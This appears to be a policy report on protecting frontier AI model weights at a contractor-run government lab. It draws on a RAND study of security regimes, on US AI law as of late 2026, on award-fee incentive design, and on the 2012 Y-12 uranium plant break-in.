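In a study for RAND, Mitch and colleagues compared the rules for chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear reactors, contractors with classified information, contractors with other sensitive defence information, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards. Their text counts seven regimes, but their list has these eight. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025, though few of them worked at AI labs at the time.

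They concluded that a regime needs four elements: an overseer with enough authority, staff and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify compliance; and a way to enforce it. Where one was weak, compliance tended to suffer. The electricity industry ran voluntary standards for years, and some companies did not fully follow them until a 2005 law made penalties possible. Health regulators had the legal power but too few people to oversee the more than one million organisations covered by health privacy rules. Their investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while complaints and data breaches rose.

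Inspection would be easier for an AI sponsor because it would have only one site to watch. It might still struggle to find inspectors who understand a frontier training cluster, because AI companies pay such people so well.

#### Letting operators vouch for themselves

Many regimes save money by letting organisations certify their own compliance. Mitch and colleagues found that self-certification was not enough without audits or another independent check. The Department of Defense at first let contractors attest that they met its cybersecurity rules. When auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019, they found that some did not require a second proof of identity after a password (multifactor authentication). Others were slow to deal with known software flaws or protected sensitive information poorly. The department later required many contractors to undergo independent assessment to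 stay eligible for contracts. Health regulators also relied on self-assessments at first, and when they began auditing a sample of organisations, they found that many lacked basic safeguards.

These cases are good evidence that organisations overstate their own compliance. The contractors had agreed to specific rules to win federal work, much as the operator of an AI lab would. The violation for poor self-assessment at Y-12 supports the same conclusion. The audits provide less evidence on whether inspection prevents theft, because they measured safeguards rather than thefts.

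Outside inspections can also miss serious flaws. In the payment card industry, companies use scanning tools to look for weaknesses in their networks. Independent researchers found that some tools did not consistently detect known flaws, so businesses with serious ones sometimes received certificates. A sponsor would need to test its inspectors as well as its operator, for example by planting a weakness and checking whether the inspectors find it.

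#### Why regulators rarely punish

Regulators in these industries had strong penalties available but used them sparingly. They usually gave an organisation that broke the rules a list of faults and a deadline, and kept fines for serious, repeated or wilful breaches. Under the proposal Mitch and colleagues outline, an AI lab might have 30 days to correct a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one, and would face a fine only if it missed the deadline.

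Giving the operator help and a deadline can get faults in the protection of model weights corrected before a theft, which is what the sponsor wants. An operator that expects this response is also more likely to admit a problem than one that expects to lose $10 million for it. Such leniency may sometimes be a sign of weakness, and it becomes dangerous when the same faults keep returning and the operator learns that it will always get another deadline.

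The proposed fines range from $100,000 for late reports and gaps in documentation to $10 million or more for systemic failures, plus perhaps $5 million for each further day. A cap, for instance 2% of annual revenue, would keep them proportionate. At a contractor-run lab, the size of the cap would depend heavily on whether revenue included reimbursed costs. For an operator the size of the one at Y-12 and Pantex, the cap would be about $36 million, nearly a full year's fee, if those costs were included, and about $800,000 if only the fee counted.

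#### Four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues then rated four ways of improving security at private AI developers.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
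| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

Under the first option, a federal institute would set detailed rules for basic safeguards and outcome-based rules for defending against foreign states. Developers of the riskiest models would submit a security plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and undergo inspections and break-in tests by teams from the NSA or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Employees could report violations confidentially to the regulator.

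These ratings are informed judgements about how each option would probably work, not measurements. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that public data on security performance were too limited for firm conclusions about which regime produces the best security. The study therefore cannot show that mandatory rules have prevented more thefts than voluntary ones, but it does show fairly well what goes wrong when a regime lacks staff, authority or independent checks.

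The study also shows that rules based on a statute can lapse. The law behind the chemical plant rules expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them. A security clause in an operating contract would last as long as the contract, whatever Congress did.

### What US law asks of AI developers as of December 2026

No federal statute sets a security standard that private AI companies must meet for their model weights. Companies that handle classified or sensitive defence information must follow the rules for that information, but those rules do not treat a company's own weights as a national security asset. A new government lab would therefore have no existing federal standard to copy.

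In June 2026 the president issued Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security, and the administration followed it with a framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system for AI models. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. Outsiders could not check whether it included any duty to protect weights, and a company could hardly comply with a requirement it had not seen.

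The September order dealt with terminology. It replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that federal agencies must now prefer the new term in official documents. On the same day, 29 September, the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Nvidia signed a separate accord. The companies promised to set up internal controls and oversight teams, hire outside auditors, and have a separate committee review the auditors' findings (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

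The accord includes the outside checks that Mitch and colleagues found essential, but Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". A company that ignored its auditors would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

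#### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill on the subject is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. It would require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that includes cybersecurity to protect nonpublic weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer". A large developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over three years, has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each would need a yearly audit by a third party with no financial interest in the company.

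Developers would still write their own frameworks, so the audit alone would not catch a company that followed a weak one. To address this, the bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days. It would also require the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the three years, to have a licensed outside body judge whether their safeguards were adequate. A *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office puts the maximum penalty for most breaches at $1 million per violation per day.

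Developers would also have to report any unauthorised access to, or copying of, a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident". Some of the bill's duties probably would not apply to a government lab. The bill covers models that someone makes available or uses in interstate or foreign commerce, which might exclude a model that only cleared federal staff could use. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which the safety frameworks exist to manage, also excludes lawful federal government activity. A sponsor that wanted these duties to bind its operator would be wise to copy them into the contract.

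The bill's prospects are uncertain. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

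#### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, but it lets each developer decide the level of protection.

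SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts the theft of weights as one only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model and used it for research, the developer might never have to report it. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so its reporting rule is considerably stronger. It would also stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, and Rep. Trahan's office names all three state laws as targets of that clause.

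States are also introducing independent audits. Illinois will require them every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California set up systems in September to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

State law would probably do little to protect model weights at a government lab. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that a federally owned site doing federal work is shielded from direct state regulation, even if a private contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly allows such regulation. The case concerned a contractor-run uranium plant in Ohio, an arrangement close to that of a government AI lab. The operator of such a lab in California might therefore have fewer obligations under state law than a private AI company in the state.

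#### Calls for federal rules

Demand for binding rules grew over the autumn. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other organisations wrote to the Senate asking for independent audits and mandatory standards set by the government (ARI, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell released a plan that called for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

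Two proposals from November address theft more directly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies and the national laboratories sort AI models into hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. The agencies would publish the levels within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, where they would have full access to sites and models and test whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse. The proposal compares these examiners to the federal examiners of large banks and nuclear power plants, and to the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories.

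Embedded examiners would be easier to arrange at a government-owned lab than at a private company. The sponsor already has the right to enter its own buildings, and the Department of Energy keeps federal field offices at its weapons sites. Keeping the examiners independent would be difficult. Examiners who work alongside the operator's staff for years may come to see its problems as the operator does, so the sponsor might do better to borrow examiners from another agency and rotate them.

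Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. At a government-owned lab, that responsibility would be federal from the first day, but the sponsor would still have to decide how much of it to delegate to the operator.

### Cost, delay and box-ticking

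Critics of security rules usually complain that they cost too much. Mitch and colleagues give government-enforced standards their worst rating for cost. Small companies suffer most, because they lack security teams to write plans and gather evidence, and some stay out of defence work. Strict rules could also slow large developers and help competitors abroad that face no such rules.

The worry about burdening small companies hardly applies to a government lab, because the sponsor reimburses the cost of security and a small start-up is unlikely to bid for the contract. The worry about speed is more serious, since a lab that falls two years behind may have no weights worth protecting. But a foreign competitor benefits from lax security as well as from slow research. If the lab finishes a model six months sooner and a rival state copies it within a week, the government loses the lead it paid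 for.

This reply is stronger for some rules than for others. Limiting read access to the weights would probably slow the lab's work only a little, but forbidding all outside software might slow it a great deal. A sponsor could ask inspectors to record the delay each requirement causes, then drop those that cause long delays and stop few mock attacks.

Box-ticking is a different problem, in which the lab puts resources into compliance but gains little security. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may treat compliance as completing a list of steps, and then assume they are secure. Rigid rules can also fit a site badly. If a university keeps dangerous chemicals in one building, a rule requiring a perimeter fence would make it enclose much of an open campus, when better locks on that building would do more good. An AI lab could similarly waste effort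 encrypting a disk that nobody can reach while leaving an old copy of the weights on a test server. Rules can also fall behind attackers' methods.

Outcome-based requirements avoid some of this, but they give a reluctant operator more room to do too little. One security manager found the detailed rules for classified contractors easier to follow because they were unambiguous. Most of the regimes in the RAND study combine the two approaches. The payment card standard, for instance, lists detailed safeguards but lets a company use a different one if it can show that the alternative meets the same objective.

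Mock attacks are the best answer to the objection that inspections become box-ticking. A checklist would not reveal a forgotten copy of the weights on a test server, but a federal team with a month to look might well find it. An operator that expects such a team every quarter has a reason to search first. For this to work, the sponsor would have to treat the theft of a dummy file in a mock attack as a failure, even if all the paperwork was in order.

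An operator that has followed every directive can also use its compliance as a defence after a theft. It will argue that the sponsor chose the safeguards and should take the blame, and the sponsor's officials may be glad to agree, since they approved the plan. That would weaken the threat of replacement when the sponsor most needs it. The contract could state that meeting the listed requirements does not excuse a theft. Bidders would probably want a higher fee for taking that risk, and some might refuse it where the likely thief is a foreign state with a billion dollars to spend.

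## The case for tying the operator's fee to security

An operator that fails an inspection usually gets a list of faults and a deadline, and one that fails badly enough may lose its contract. Many lapses at an AI lab would call for a penalty between these two. An engineer might leave a copy of the model weights on a test server for a month, or managers might put off a review of who can read the weights until a training run ends. The sponsor can punish lapses like these by cutting the award fee.

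### Why a fee might work

Suppose the sponsor offers a fee of $40 million a year and ties 20% of it, or $8 million, to security. Under the grading table NNSA used at Y-12 in 2012, a "very good" grade earned at most 90% of the money for a goal and a "satisfactory" grade at most 50%. If the operator's grade fell from "very good" to "satisfactory", the most it could earn for security would drop by $3.2 million, from $7.2 million to $4 million. Its parent companies would probably ask why, but nobody would have to leave the site and the sponsor wouldn't have to look for a new operator.

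The sponsor can change the fee terms every year. If attackers find a new way to steal weights, next year's plan can reward the operator for blocking it. The incentive also lasts until the end of the contract. An operator in its final year has little future profit to lose, but it can still lose that year's fee.

A fee can also change a decision cheaply. In the earlier invented example, the operator refused to move the weights to an isolated network because the move would leave it $2 million a year worse off. An extra $3 million a year for having the network would reverse that choice. To get the same result from the threat of replacement, the sponsor would have to raise the operator's stake from $300 million to more than $400 million. The network cut the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points, so each extra dollar at stake added only two cents a year to the network's value to the operator.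 The fee works this well only if the sponsor can tell whether the network is isolated, and much of the argument against the fee depends on that condition.

### How the sponsor decides the fee

The process starts with a written plan. For Y-12, NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2012 Performance Evaluation Plan* (2011) divided the fee into 65% for essential work, 25% for harder "stretch" goals and 10% for targets that several sites had to meet together. The operator's staff commented on drafts, and its president signed the final version. At least 40% of the fee at risk depended on officials' judgement. Much of the rest was tied to specific deliverables, each worth a set amount.

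Officials graded the judged part on a five-step scale:

| Grade | Share of the fee earned |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 91–100% |
| Very good | 76–90% |
| Good | 51–75% |
| Satisfactory | 1–50% |
| Unsatisfactory | 0% |

During the year, federal staff at the site monitored the work and gave the operator feedback. The operator could draw up to 35% of the total fee in monthly instalments. After the year ended, it had five days to submit an optional self-assessment. The manager of the federal site office, advised by a board that included the official in charge of security, then proposed a fee. A senior official at headquarters made the final decision, normally within 70 days of the end of the year, and the operator could not veto it.

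NNSA sends the operator its decision in a letter. *Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Fee*, the letter for Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, tied 20% of the at-risk fee to the nuclear weapons goal and awarded the operator 91% of that share.

The "conditional payment of fee" clause in these contracts also lets the sponsor cut fee that the operator has already earned through good grades if there is a serious failure. The Department of Energy's standard version sorts failures into three degrees, and a first-degree failure costs the operator between 26% and 100% of its fee. One way a failure can qualify as first-degree is by causing more than $2.5 million in property damage or clean-up costs, according to a passage quoted by the advocacy group Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2014).

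That test suits a fire or a chemical spill, but copying weights damages nothing and leaves nothing to clean up. The standard clause also covers failures to protect classified information, so it could apply if the sponsor had classified the weights. It would be safer for the sponsor to list unauthorised copying of the weights as a first-degree failure.

### What the break-in cost Y-12's operator

In July 2012 three protesters reached the building at Y-12 that stores bomb-grade uranium. That year's fee decision is the best available example of a sponsor using the fee to punish a security failure. The totals below come from *Security breach costs B&W Y-12 $12.2 million* (Huotari, 2013), a local news report on NNSA's evaluation.

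| Fiscal year 2012 | Amount | Share of available fee |
|---|---|---|
| Available | $60.9 million | 100% |
| Earned | $35.9 million | 59% |
| Lost over the break-in | $12.2 million | 20% |
| Lost for other reasons | $12.8 million | 21% |

Of the $12.2 million the operator lost, about $2.2 million was its entire fee for the security goals, less than 4% of the available fee. NNSA took the other $10 million as an overall adjustment for management.

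Before the break-in, about $2.2 million of the operator's fee depended on security under the fee plan. The much larger adjustment was at the official's discretion, and the managers may not have expected it. A penalty deters only if the operator expects it, so the sponsor of an AI lab could announce in advance how much of its fee the operator would lose after a theft or a successful mock theft.

The fee lost over the break-in was small beside the cost of running the plant. A 7.7% budget cut in fiscal year 2013 took $80 million from Y-12, which implies yearly funding of about $1.04 billion. The lost fee was about 1.2% of that. But it was a quarter of the $48.1 million that the operator would otherwise have earned, which would matter more to shareholders.

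NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* for fiscal year 2012 said that the break-in alone would justify paying none of the fee for the "Operations" goal, which included security. But NNSA graded the goal "satisfactory", crediting the operator with two months of rapid repairs and acceptable work elsewhere. This rewarded the operator for fixing the problems quickly, which is one attraction of a flexible fee. It also let good work on waste and radiation protection help offset a complete failure of physical security.

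### The grades before and after

NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* for fiscal year 2011 covers the last full year before the break-in. The table shows its grades alongside those for the next three periods. In 2012, "pass" meant good or better.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | October 2013 to June 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security management | Excellent | Unsatisfactory | No separate grade | No separate grade |
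| Physical security | Good | Unsatisfactory | No separate grade | No separate grade |
| Information protection | Excellent | Pass | No separate grade | No separate grade |
| Cyber security | Very good | Very good | No separate grade | No separate grade |
| Wider goal that included security | Very good | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Good |

The 2011 grades gave no useful warning. Federal staff carried out 220 assessments of security management that year and concluded that the programme was working at a high level, and the operator received the highest available grade for managing security. The text of the report did mention that the operator kept having trouble controlling its locks and keys, that officials had to order it to report three security incidents, and that they thought it had not examined its own failings closely enough. A careful reader might have worried that the operator was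 slow to admit problems.

The information protection grade is more troubling for an AI lab, because weights are information. The operator reported ten incidents of a type NNSA called "representative of compromised classified information", yet it still received an "excellent". Officials were impressed that it had reviewed the programme and introduced a new security policy. The operator's grade for cyber security was "very good". Intruders had broken into an internet-facing application, and the operator then discovered that the server held real data instead of the test data it expected, but no classified or sensitive information was lost. A similar mistake at an AI lab could put real weights on a server that staff believed held a dummy file.

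It is harder to say whether the fee cut improved security. Federal staff recorded 24 new security findings in fiscal year 2013 and the operator closed eight, according to NNSA's *Babcock & Wilcox Technical Services Y-12, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2013). By September, 49 findings were open. On the first anniversary of the break-in, someone accidentally fired a machine gun inside an armoured vehicle. Officials did not expect the full benefit of the repairs until 2015.

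The next evaluation was somewhat better. By June 2014 the operator had closed 22 of 25 corrective plans from a 2012 inspection. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) for Y-12 records that an outside team tried several times to get into the operator's networks and failed. But officials still thought the security programme had "not matured enough to sustain effective performance", after guards did poorly in a test and staff mishandled nuclear material and classified papers.

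The wider goal's rise from "satisfactory" to "good" is weak evidence of better security, because NNSA had changed what the goal covered. In 2013 the goal combined security with safety, construction, business systems and much else, and it accounted for 53% of the fee at risk, compared with 25% for the 2014 version. The operator had also replaced its security leadership and taken over the guard force, and in January 2013 it learned that it had lost the competition for the next contract. Any of these changes could have affected security as much as the fee cut did. To learn whether its fee was working, a sponsor would need to grade weight protection separately and keep the definition the same each year.

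### A bigger cut at Los Alamos

The largest fee cut came two years later and was unrelated to theft. A drum of plutonium waste that Los Alamos had mishandled erupted in an underground dump in New Mexico in February 2014. NNSA judged this a first-degree failure and paid the operator $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015).

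The cut went beyond the graded fee. Nuclear Watch New Mexico put the fixed fee at $17 million, so NNSA must have withheld most of that too. For 2008, an ordinary year, NNSA paid the same operator a fixed fee of $22 million and $41.5 million of the $51.3 million at risk, and extended its contract by a year (NNSA 2008).

This time NNSA granted no extension and revoked the earlier one, so the contract would now end on 1 October 2017 (*NNSA cuts funding for LANL contractor*, Physics Today, 2015). If a typical year was worth about $60 million in fees, the lost year may have cost the operator roughly as much as the fee cut. An AI sponsor could likewise use extra contract years as a reward larger than any single year's fee.

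Officials had sometimes been more lenient. Shortly before the decision, watchdog groups complained in POGO's *LANS' performance award fees for FY 2014* (2014) that the operator had received earlier extensions "through waivers to performance standards". They asked for the incentive fee to be cut by at least half.

Los Alamos shows that a sponsor can take nearly the whole fee and keep the lab running, but not that it would do so after a security lapse. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) for Los Alamos noted positive work in security, even though it rated the operations goal as a whole "unsatisfactory". The waste accident contaminated a site and disrupted the whole weapons complex. The break-in at Y-12 did little physical damage and cost its operator a fifth of the available fee. Copying a file would do no physical damage, so officials might find a severe cut harder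 to justify unless the contract already required one.

### Paying for research can crowd out security

The main objection to the fee comes from *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. The paper considers a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measured tasks makes the worker neglect the others. For example, a teacher who earns a bonus for test scores might spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching clear speech.

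An AI lab's sponsor can easily see whether a model finished training on time and how it scored on a benchmark. Security is harder to judge because the main result of good security is that no thefts occur, and a careless lab can also go years without a theft.

Suppose the sponsor can measure research perfectly and security not at all. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the best reward for an extra unit of research effort is then

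B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ is the value to the sponsor of that extra unit, B₂ is the value of an extra unit of security effort, and k is how much security effort each extra unit of research displaces. If an hour of research is worth $100, an hour of security work is worth $300, and each extra hour of research displaces 15 minutes of security work, the best reward is $100 − ¼ × $300 = $25. If it displaces 20 minutes, the best reward is zero. The sponsor should therefore pay less for research even though it values research highly.

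Y-12's records fit this theory fairly well. NNSA told officials to use the priced incentives in its 2012 plan to reward milestones and products "rather than processes or work plans". That makes sense for warhead parts, but security is largely a process. The three priced incentives for security, worth $393,600 together, were for equipment. In 2011 NNSA praised the project to install a new alarm system for making up lost time, which was easier to grade than how well the alarms worked. A year later it called the way the system worked "completely unacceptable" and said it had contributed to the break-in.

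Savings are easy to measure too. The 2011 report credited the security managers with more than $8.39 million in savings and avoided costs from a new policy, and with saving $250,000 a year by dropping explosive detection that officials considered unnecessary. Those decisions may have been right, but an operator can prove that it saved money much more easily than it can prove that security did not suffer.

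More measurements alone will not solve this. Y-12's operator tracked over 400, but NNSA found that the operator had not worked out which ones mattered for its most important systems.

### Whether award fees follow results

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has found that agencies often pay award fees whatever the outcome. In *DOD Has Paid Billions in Award and Incentive Fees Regardless of Acquisition Outcomes* (2005), GAO examined 93 Department of Defense contracts and found that the typical contractor with an award fee received 90% of the money available. Some were working on weapons programmes that were badly late or over budget. In 2009 GAO looked at five agencies, including the Department of Energy, and found that most had no method for judging whether award fees improved performance.

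The fees NNSA pays its operators do vary. For fiscal year 2014, the operator of its Kansas City plant earned 96% of its at-risk fee while the operator of Los Alamos earned 9%, according to ExchangeMonitor's *KC Plant Contractor Honeywell Tops NNSA FY14 Fee Earners* (2015). Officials were willing to withhold money after a public failure. It is harder to withhold it when security is getting worse but nothing has happened yet, and officials did not do so at Y-12 in 2011.

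### A security gate or flat pay

One reply to Holmström and Milgrom is to make security a condition for earning the rest of the fee. NNSA used a limited version of this at Y-12. To earn any "stretch" fee in a category of work, the operator needed a grade of "very good" on the essential work in that category and success on 80% of its priced incentives. After the break-in, the operator failed this test for operations and could not earn the stretch fee in that category, but it could still earn stretch fee for weapons work and business management.

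A sponsor could apply such a gate to an AI lab operator's whole fee. An operator that failed on security would then earn nothing, even if it finished a model early, so good research could no longer make up for badly guarded weights. The operator would have a strong reason to meet the required standard but little reason to exceed it.

The gate could also make officials reluctant to fail an operator. They softened the Operations grade at Y-12 when much less money depended on it. And an operator that failed in the first month would have no fee left to earn for the next eleven. The sponsor could let it earn back part of the money by fixing the fault, or could grade security every quarter.

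Better measurement would weaken the objection. If a federal team regularly tried to copy a dummy file off the site, the sponsor could tie a large part of the fee to the results. The tests would have to vary, because exercises at Y-12 in the year of the break-in had rated the guards highly effective against the attackers they were training to fight, but the intruders were peace protesters.

The other reply is flat pay, which is the best contract in Holmström and Milgrom's own model when an important task is hard to measure and rewards for other work would displace it. The sponsor would pay the same fee whether or not a training run finished on time. A flat fee can still be withheld, as most of the fixed fee at Los Alamos was. A sponsor could pay $40 million a year with no bonus for research and reserve the right to withhold all of it after a serious security failure.

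Without research bonuses, the sponsor would depend on the operator's wish to keep the contract and its researchers' interest in building good models to motivate good research. At a frontier lab, that interest is probably strong enough that the sponsor would lose little by dropping the bonuses.

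## What the 2012 break-in at the Y-12 uranium plant shows

In July 2012 the government was already using all four kinds of pressure on the operator of Y-12, but three protesters still cut their way to the country's main store of bomb-grade uranium. Supporters of replacement cite the case because companies lost contracts after it, while supporters of rules and inspection cite it because federal staff knew security equipment was broken and left it that way.

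### The night of 28 July

Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that fiscal year, and two companies shared the work. The operator, B&W Y-12, was a team led by the engineering company Babcock & Wilcox, with Bechtel as a partner. It was responsible for the fences, cameras and alarms. WSI Oak Ridge supplied about 500 guards under a separate federal contract.

The protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, crossed an outer fence without sensors before dawn, then used bolt cutters to get through three more fences around the uranium building. *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), published a month later by the Energy Department's Office of Inspector General, is the fullest public account of what went wrong.

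The alarms worked, and an officer inside the building checked them with a movable camera. The camera showed the protesters at the fence, but the officer missed them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside. A fixed camera that covered the spot had been out of service for about six months. When the protesters beat on the wall with a hammer, guards took them for maintenance workers, who sometimes arrived in the dark without warning.

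The first guard to reach the scene stayed in his vehicle to answer a call from a supervisor. He noticed the protesters only when they walked up to surrender, and then let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor had to come and secure the scene. The protesters never got inside the building, but they had painted slogans and splashed blood on its walls. Y-12 stopped operations for two weeks.

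### Who lost a job or a contract

On 10 August, NNSA sent the operator a show-cause notice with 30 days to reply. The general manager retired the same day. NNSA also put the guard company under the operator, so one company was responsible for both the cameras and the guards.

On 29 August, soon after the break-in, a federal inspector found a copy of a security test in one of the guard company's patrol vehicles, the day before guards were due to take the test. The inspector general found no evidence that the company had tried to cheat but doubted the contractors' testimony, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012).

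On 28 September, NNSA recommended dismissing the guard company, and the operator did so that evening. Huotari's *B&W Y-12 will terminate WSI Oak Ridge security contract* (2012) reported that the operator offered the unionised guards jobs at the same pay. The dismissal therefore changed the guards' management much more than the workforce. The guard who apprehended the protesters had already lost his job, and POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* argued that he took the blame for others.

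The operator, B&W Y-12, fared better than the security contractor, WSI. NNSA told B&W Y-12 that its reply to the show-cause notice did not fully resolve the problems, but extended its contract by a month (Huotari, 2012, *Federal officials recommend WSI contract termination, extend B&W Y-12 contract*). Further extensions must have followed, because B&W Y-12 was still running the plant in June 2014.

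On 8 January 2013 NNSA awarded Y-12 and Pantex together to a new operator, Consolidated Nuclear Security. Officials said they had given the break-in "due consideration", but that past performance was only one factor and did not determine the result (Huotari, 2013, *Security breach given 'due consideration' in Y-12, Pantex award*). Bechtel led the winning bid, and Babcock & Wilcox, its partner in the old team, led a losing one. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reported that NNSA expected 95% of the workers to stay.

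The new operator was supposed to take over on 1 May 2013 but did not until 1 July 2014, partly because NNSA had made mistakes in evaluating the bids. The old operator ran Y-12 for 23 months after the break-in.

### Why the cameras stayed broken

Managers at the operator and at NNSA's site office knew that Y-12 had a large backlog of broken security equipment. Both groups received a daily report listing every faulty item. The inspector general found that neither had worked out whether the faults together left part of the site exposed.

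The plant's operator had ranked its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", which allowed it to put off repairs. Daniel Poneman, the Energy Department's deputy secretary, said at a September 2012 hearing that the operator proposed such rankings and that federal officials were supposed to notice bad ones (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex*, 2013).

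The repairs were easy, and within days the operator had fixed equipment that it had left broken for months. Glenn Podonsky, who ran the department's independent inspections, testified that one camera took 24 hours to fix and that another only needed someone to reset a tripped switch. The inspector general, Gregory Friedman, suspected that the second camera had a bigger problem than the switch.

Repairs to the old security equipment waited partly because the maintenance workers were busy installing new equipment under an $85 million improvement programme, and the operator had not hired more people for it. According to ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach*, the department's inspectors later found that the operator had moved workers to the new alarm system to finish it by the end of the fiscal year. They also criticised incentives that stressed early, under-budget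 completion or "rewarded insufficient performance".

NNSA, which controlled Y-12's budget, told the plant in December 2011 to plan for less security money. Headquarters officials cited changes to the site and better technology as reasons. The guard company dropped its nightly interior patrols, cut its roving patrols and announced plans to reduce its staff by 70. Headquarters also recommended fewer alarm technicians, although Y-12 officials had asked for more. Years earlier, NNSA had left out a barrier that would have slowed anyone approaching the uranium building. Some officials told the inspector general that this was to save money, while another thought the building was strong enough without it.

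Two federal officials at the site said they had not pressed the operator to make repairs because NNSA had adopted a system that relied on contractors to check themselves. Under that system, they said, they "could no longer intervene" if the operator had identified a fault and arranged a substitute, such as sending a guard to look whenever an alarm sounded. One of the officials had also been told to evaluate only whether the contractors accomplished the mission, not how they worked.

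At a second hearing, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), NNSA's acting administrator, Neile Miller, said that nobody had set out to stop federal oversight and that the message had changed as it passed down through the organisation. But about a week before the break-in, a senior NNSA official had publicly described "eyes on, hands off" oversight as his aspiration.

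Brigadier General Sandra Finan, who led NNSA's own review, told the same hearing that the people who decided what security the sites needed also decided what to spend on it, and that they lost sight of the requirements while trying to cut costs. Junior staff reported the problems they saw, but middle managers often kept the reports from going further. NNSA's leaders therefore never chose between paying for a safeguard and accepting the risk of going without it, because the choice didn't reach them.

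The operator was at fault for ranking repairs poorly and making them slowly, but the sponsor had cut the budget and discouraged its own staff from intervening. A new operator would have faced the same budget and the same lack of intervention. This could easily happen at an AI lab if one federal office set the rules for protecting model weights and also had to find the money for them. An independent office could set the requirements, and the sponsor's leaders could accept responsibility in writing for any they decided not to fund.

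### Whether the threat of losing the contract deterred anyone

The threat of replacement was unusually strong at Y-12 that summer. The operator's contract was due to end on 30 September, with options for six more months. Babcock & Wilcox had a strong reason to avoid a scandal because it was leading one of three teams competing for the combined Y-12 and Pantex contract, as ExchangeMonitor reported in August.

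The managers may not have believed that anyone would get in. Friedman called Y-12 the "Fort Knox" of the department, and his inquiry found that confidence in its security was unjustified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the managers thought a broken camera raised the chance of a serious intrusion by one in 10,000 a year, and that an intrusion would cost the operator $400 million in future fees. The expected loss is $40,000 a year. The operator could earn $393,600 that year from its three priced incentives for security equipment, so it would have been tempted to install the new equipment before fixing the camera.

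Doubling the future fees would raise the expected loss to only $80,000. If the managers came to think the extra risk was one in 500, it would rise to $800,000. A successful mock attack could raise their estimate of the risk in this way, which is one reason inspection strengthens the threat of replacement. At an AI lab, managers who have watched a federal team copy a dummy file off the cluster would probably take the threat of losing their contract much more seriously.

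The threat of replacement may have worked better once NNSA made it explicit, because the operator then had to show progress within 30 days. But the first repairs began within a day of the break-in, almost two weeks before the show-cause notice. The guards' test was also found in the patrol vehicle while both companies were trying to keep their work, so even an immediate threat did not make everyone at the site careful.

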